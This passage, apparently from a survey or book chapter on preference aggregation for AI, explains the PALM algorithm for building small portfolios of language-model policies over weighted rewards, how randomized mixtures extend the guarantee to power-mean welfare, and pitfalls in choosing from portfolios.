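In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models, but for a different range of objectives. Their algorithm, PALM, searches for a small set of models that includes a near-optimal one for each weighted sum of several rewards, with or without a KL penalty. The rewards in their experiments are qualities such as helpfulness and brevity, but they could also be the utilities of groups.

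PALM lays out a grid of weights, then trains a model for one set of weights at a time and uses the results to identify other sets that don't need their own model. The best achievable score at a point halfway between two sets of weights can't exceed the average of the best scores at the two. Suppose policy A is best for equal weights, with a score of 0.667, and policy C is best when all the weight is on group 3, with 0.55. No policy can score above 0.608 halfway between those weights. C scores 0.55 there, which is 90.4 percent of that limit, so a developer with a 90 percent target doesn't need to train another policy for that point. At the end, PALM drops any redundant models.

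The table shows how much training this saved for the largest portfolio in each of four tasks.

| Task | Rewards | Weights in grid | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

The theoretical limit on portfolio size is far higher and grows exponentially with the number of rewards. With three rewards, the limit is about 230,000 models for a guarantee of 80 percent of the best score, minus a small fixed error. In the safety and assistant tasks, PALM mixed existing models with MOD instead of training new ones, so the portfolio mainly saved the work of evaluating many mixtures.

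PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the best scores than portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weights, with a few exceptions among small portfolios. The comparison somewhat favours PALM, because for the largest portfolios it obtained at least twice as many policies as it kept, while the alternatives kept every policy they obtained. But PALM's grid also generally beat an evenly spaced grid that went through the same search and pruning.

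Spacing the weights evenly can waste effort on models that give similar answers. In one example, models were asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. A model with equal weights on two safety-related rewards gave almost the same answer as a model with all its weight on one of them. PALM instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which produced an answer different from those of both single-reward models.

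### From weighted sums to power means

The guarantee for weighted sums doesn't hold for power means if the developer has to pick a single policy. In the earlier example with options worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the first two form a perfect portfolio for weighted sums, because one of them always scores at least 0.5. But each leaves a group with nothing, so its power mean is zero for every α ≥ 1.

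Randomizing solves this problem for policy-level aggregation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that if the developer can mix policies at random, a set containing a best policy for every weighted sum is also enough for nonlinear objectives that increase with every utility. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls such a set a convex coverage set and notes that it can be much smaller than the set of all policies that are best for some weights.

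If an approximate portfolio reaches at least a fraction γ of the best score for every weighted sum of the groups' utilities, then for every α some random mixture of its policies gives each group at least γ times the utility it would get under the best policy for that α. Otherwise, for some weights, these scaled utilities would have a higher weighted sum than any policy in the portfolio achieves, which would contradict the guarantee. The same argument works with a KL penalty if the developer subtracts it from every group's utility before combining the utilities, as Xiong and Singh do.

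For example, for any weights, at least one of A and C reaches 92 percent or more of the best weighted sum. A developer who has never found B can choose A 26 percent of the time and C 74 percent of the time. The groups then get average utilities of about 0.64, 0.64 and 0.46, each 92 percent of what the group would get under B.

None of this helps with response-level aggregation, because a portfolio for weighted sums can leave out compromise responses such as (0.4, 0.4) entirely.

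### Choosing from a portfolio

A portfolio lets people choose between policies they can inspect instead of arguing about an abstract parameter. For the health calls, Kim and colleagues show how three policies affect women of different ages and levels of education. The staff can discuss these effects without knowing what a power mean is. If one policy is near-optimal at every α, the developer may not need to choose a value for α.

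Before drawing that conclusion, the developer has to check the zero point of the utilities. Adding 1 to every utility in the example raises B's lowest share from 91 to 97 percent, and A's from 36 to 77 percent. Adding 100 raises every policy's share above 99 percent, which makes α seem irrelevant. With the exponential mean, a developer can avoid this by measuring the shortfall as a difference rather than a share. B is never more than 0.05 below the best of the three policies at any k, whatever constant the developer adds.

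A policy can also achieve a high share of the best possible welfare while being disastrous for one group. If ten groups each have a utility of 0.5 and one of them drops to zero, the sum keeps 90 percent of its value. At α = 0, a portfolio with a 90 percent target could therefore offer the outcome with the ruined group in place of the equal one. The share would be 81 percent at α = 0.5 and zero from α = 1 upwards, so the risk is greatest at the utilitarian end. The group-by-group guarantee for mixtures rules this out, which is a good reason to prefer it where randomizing is acceptable.

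Different portfolios can also meet the same target. With a target of 85 percent, B alone is a valid portfolio, and so is the pair A and C. A committee that sees only A and C would have to choose between the extremes and might never learn that B exists. It would help to show every group's utility under each policy and the range of α for which that policy is best, but whoever sets the target and the method would still influence the decision.

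Some developers can avoid choosing one policy by offering several. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) build portfolios that cover people instead of values of α. They analysed about 89,000 votes between pairs of answers from 52 language models, and counted a vote as covered if some ranking in the portfolio predicted it well enough. Five rankings covered over 96 percent of the votes, compared with 21 percent for a single global ranking. A portfolio of six models covered twice as many votes as the top six models in the global ranking. This approach needs a way to match each user with a suitable model, and it doesn't help when everyone must share one policy, as when a health programme has a fixed number of calls to allocate.
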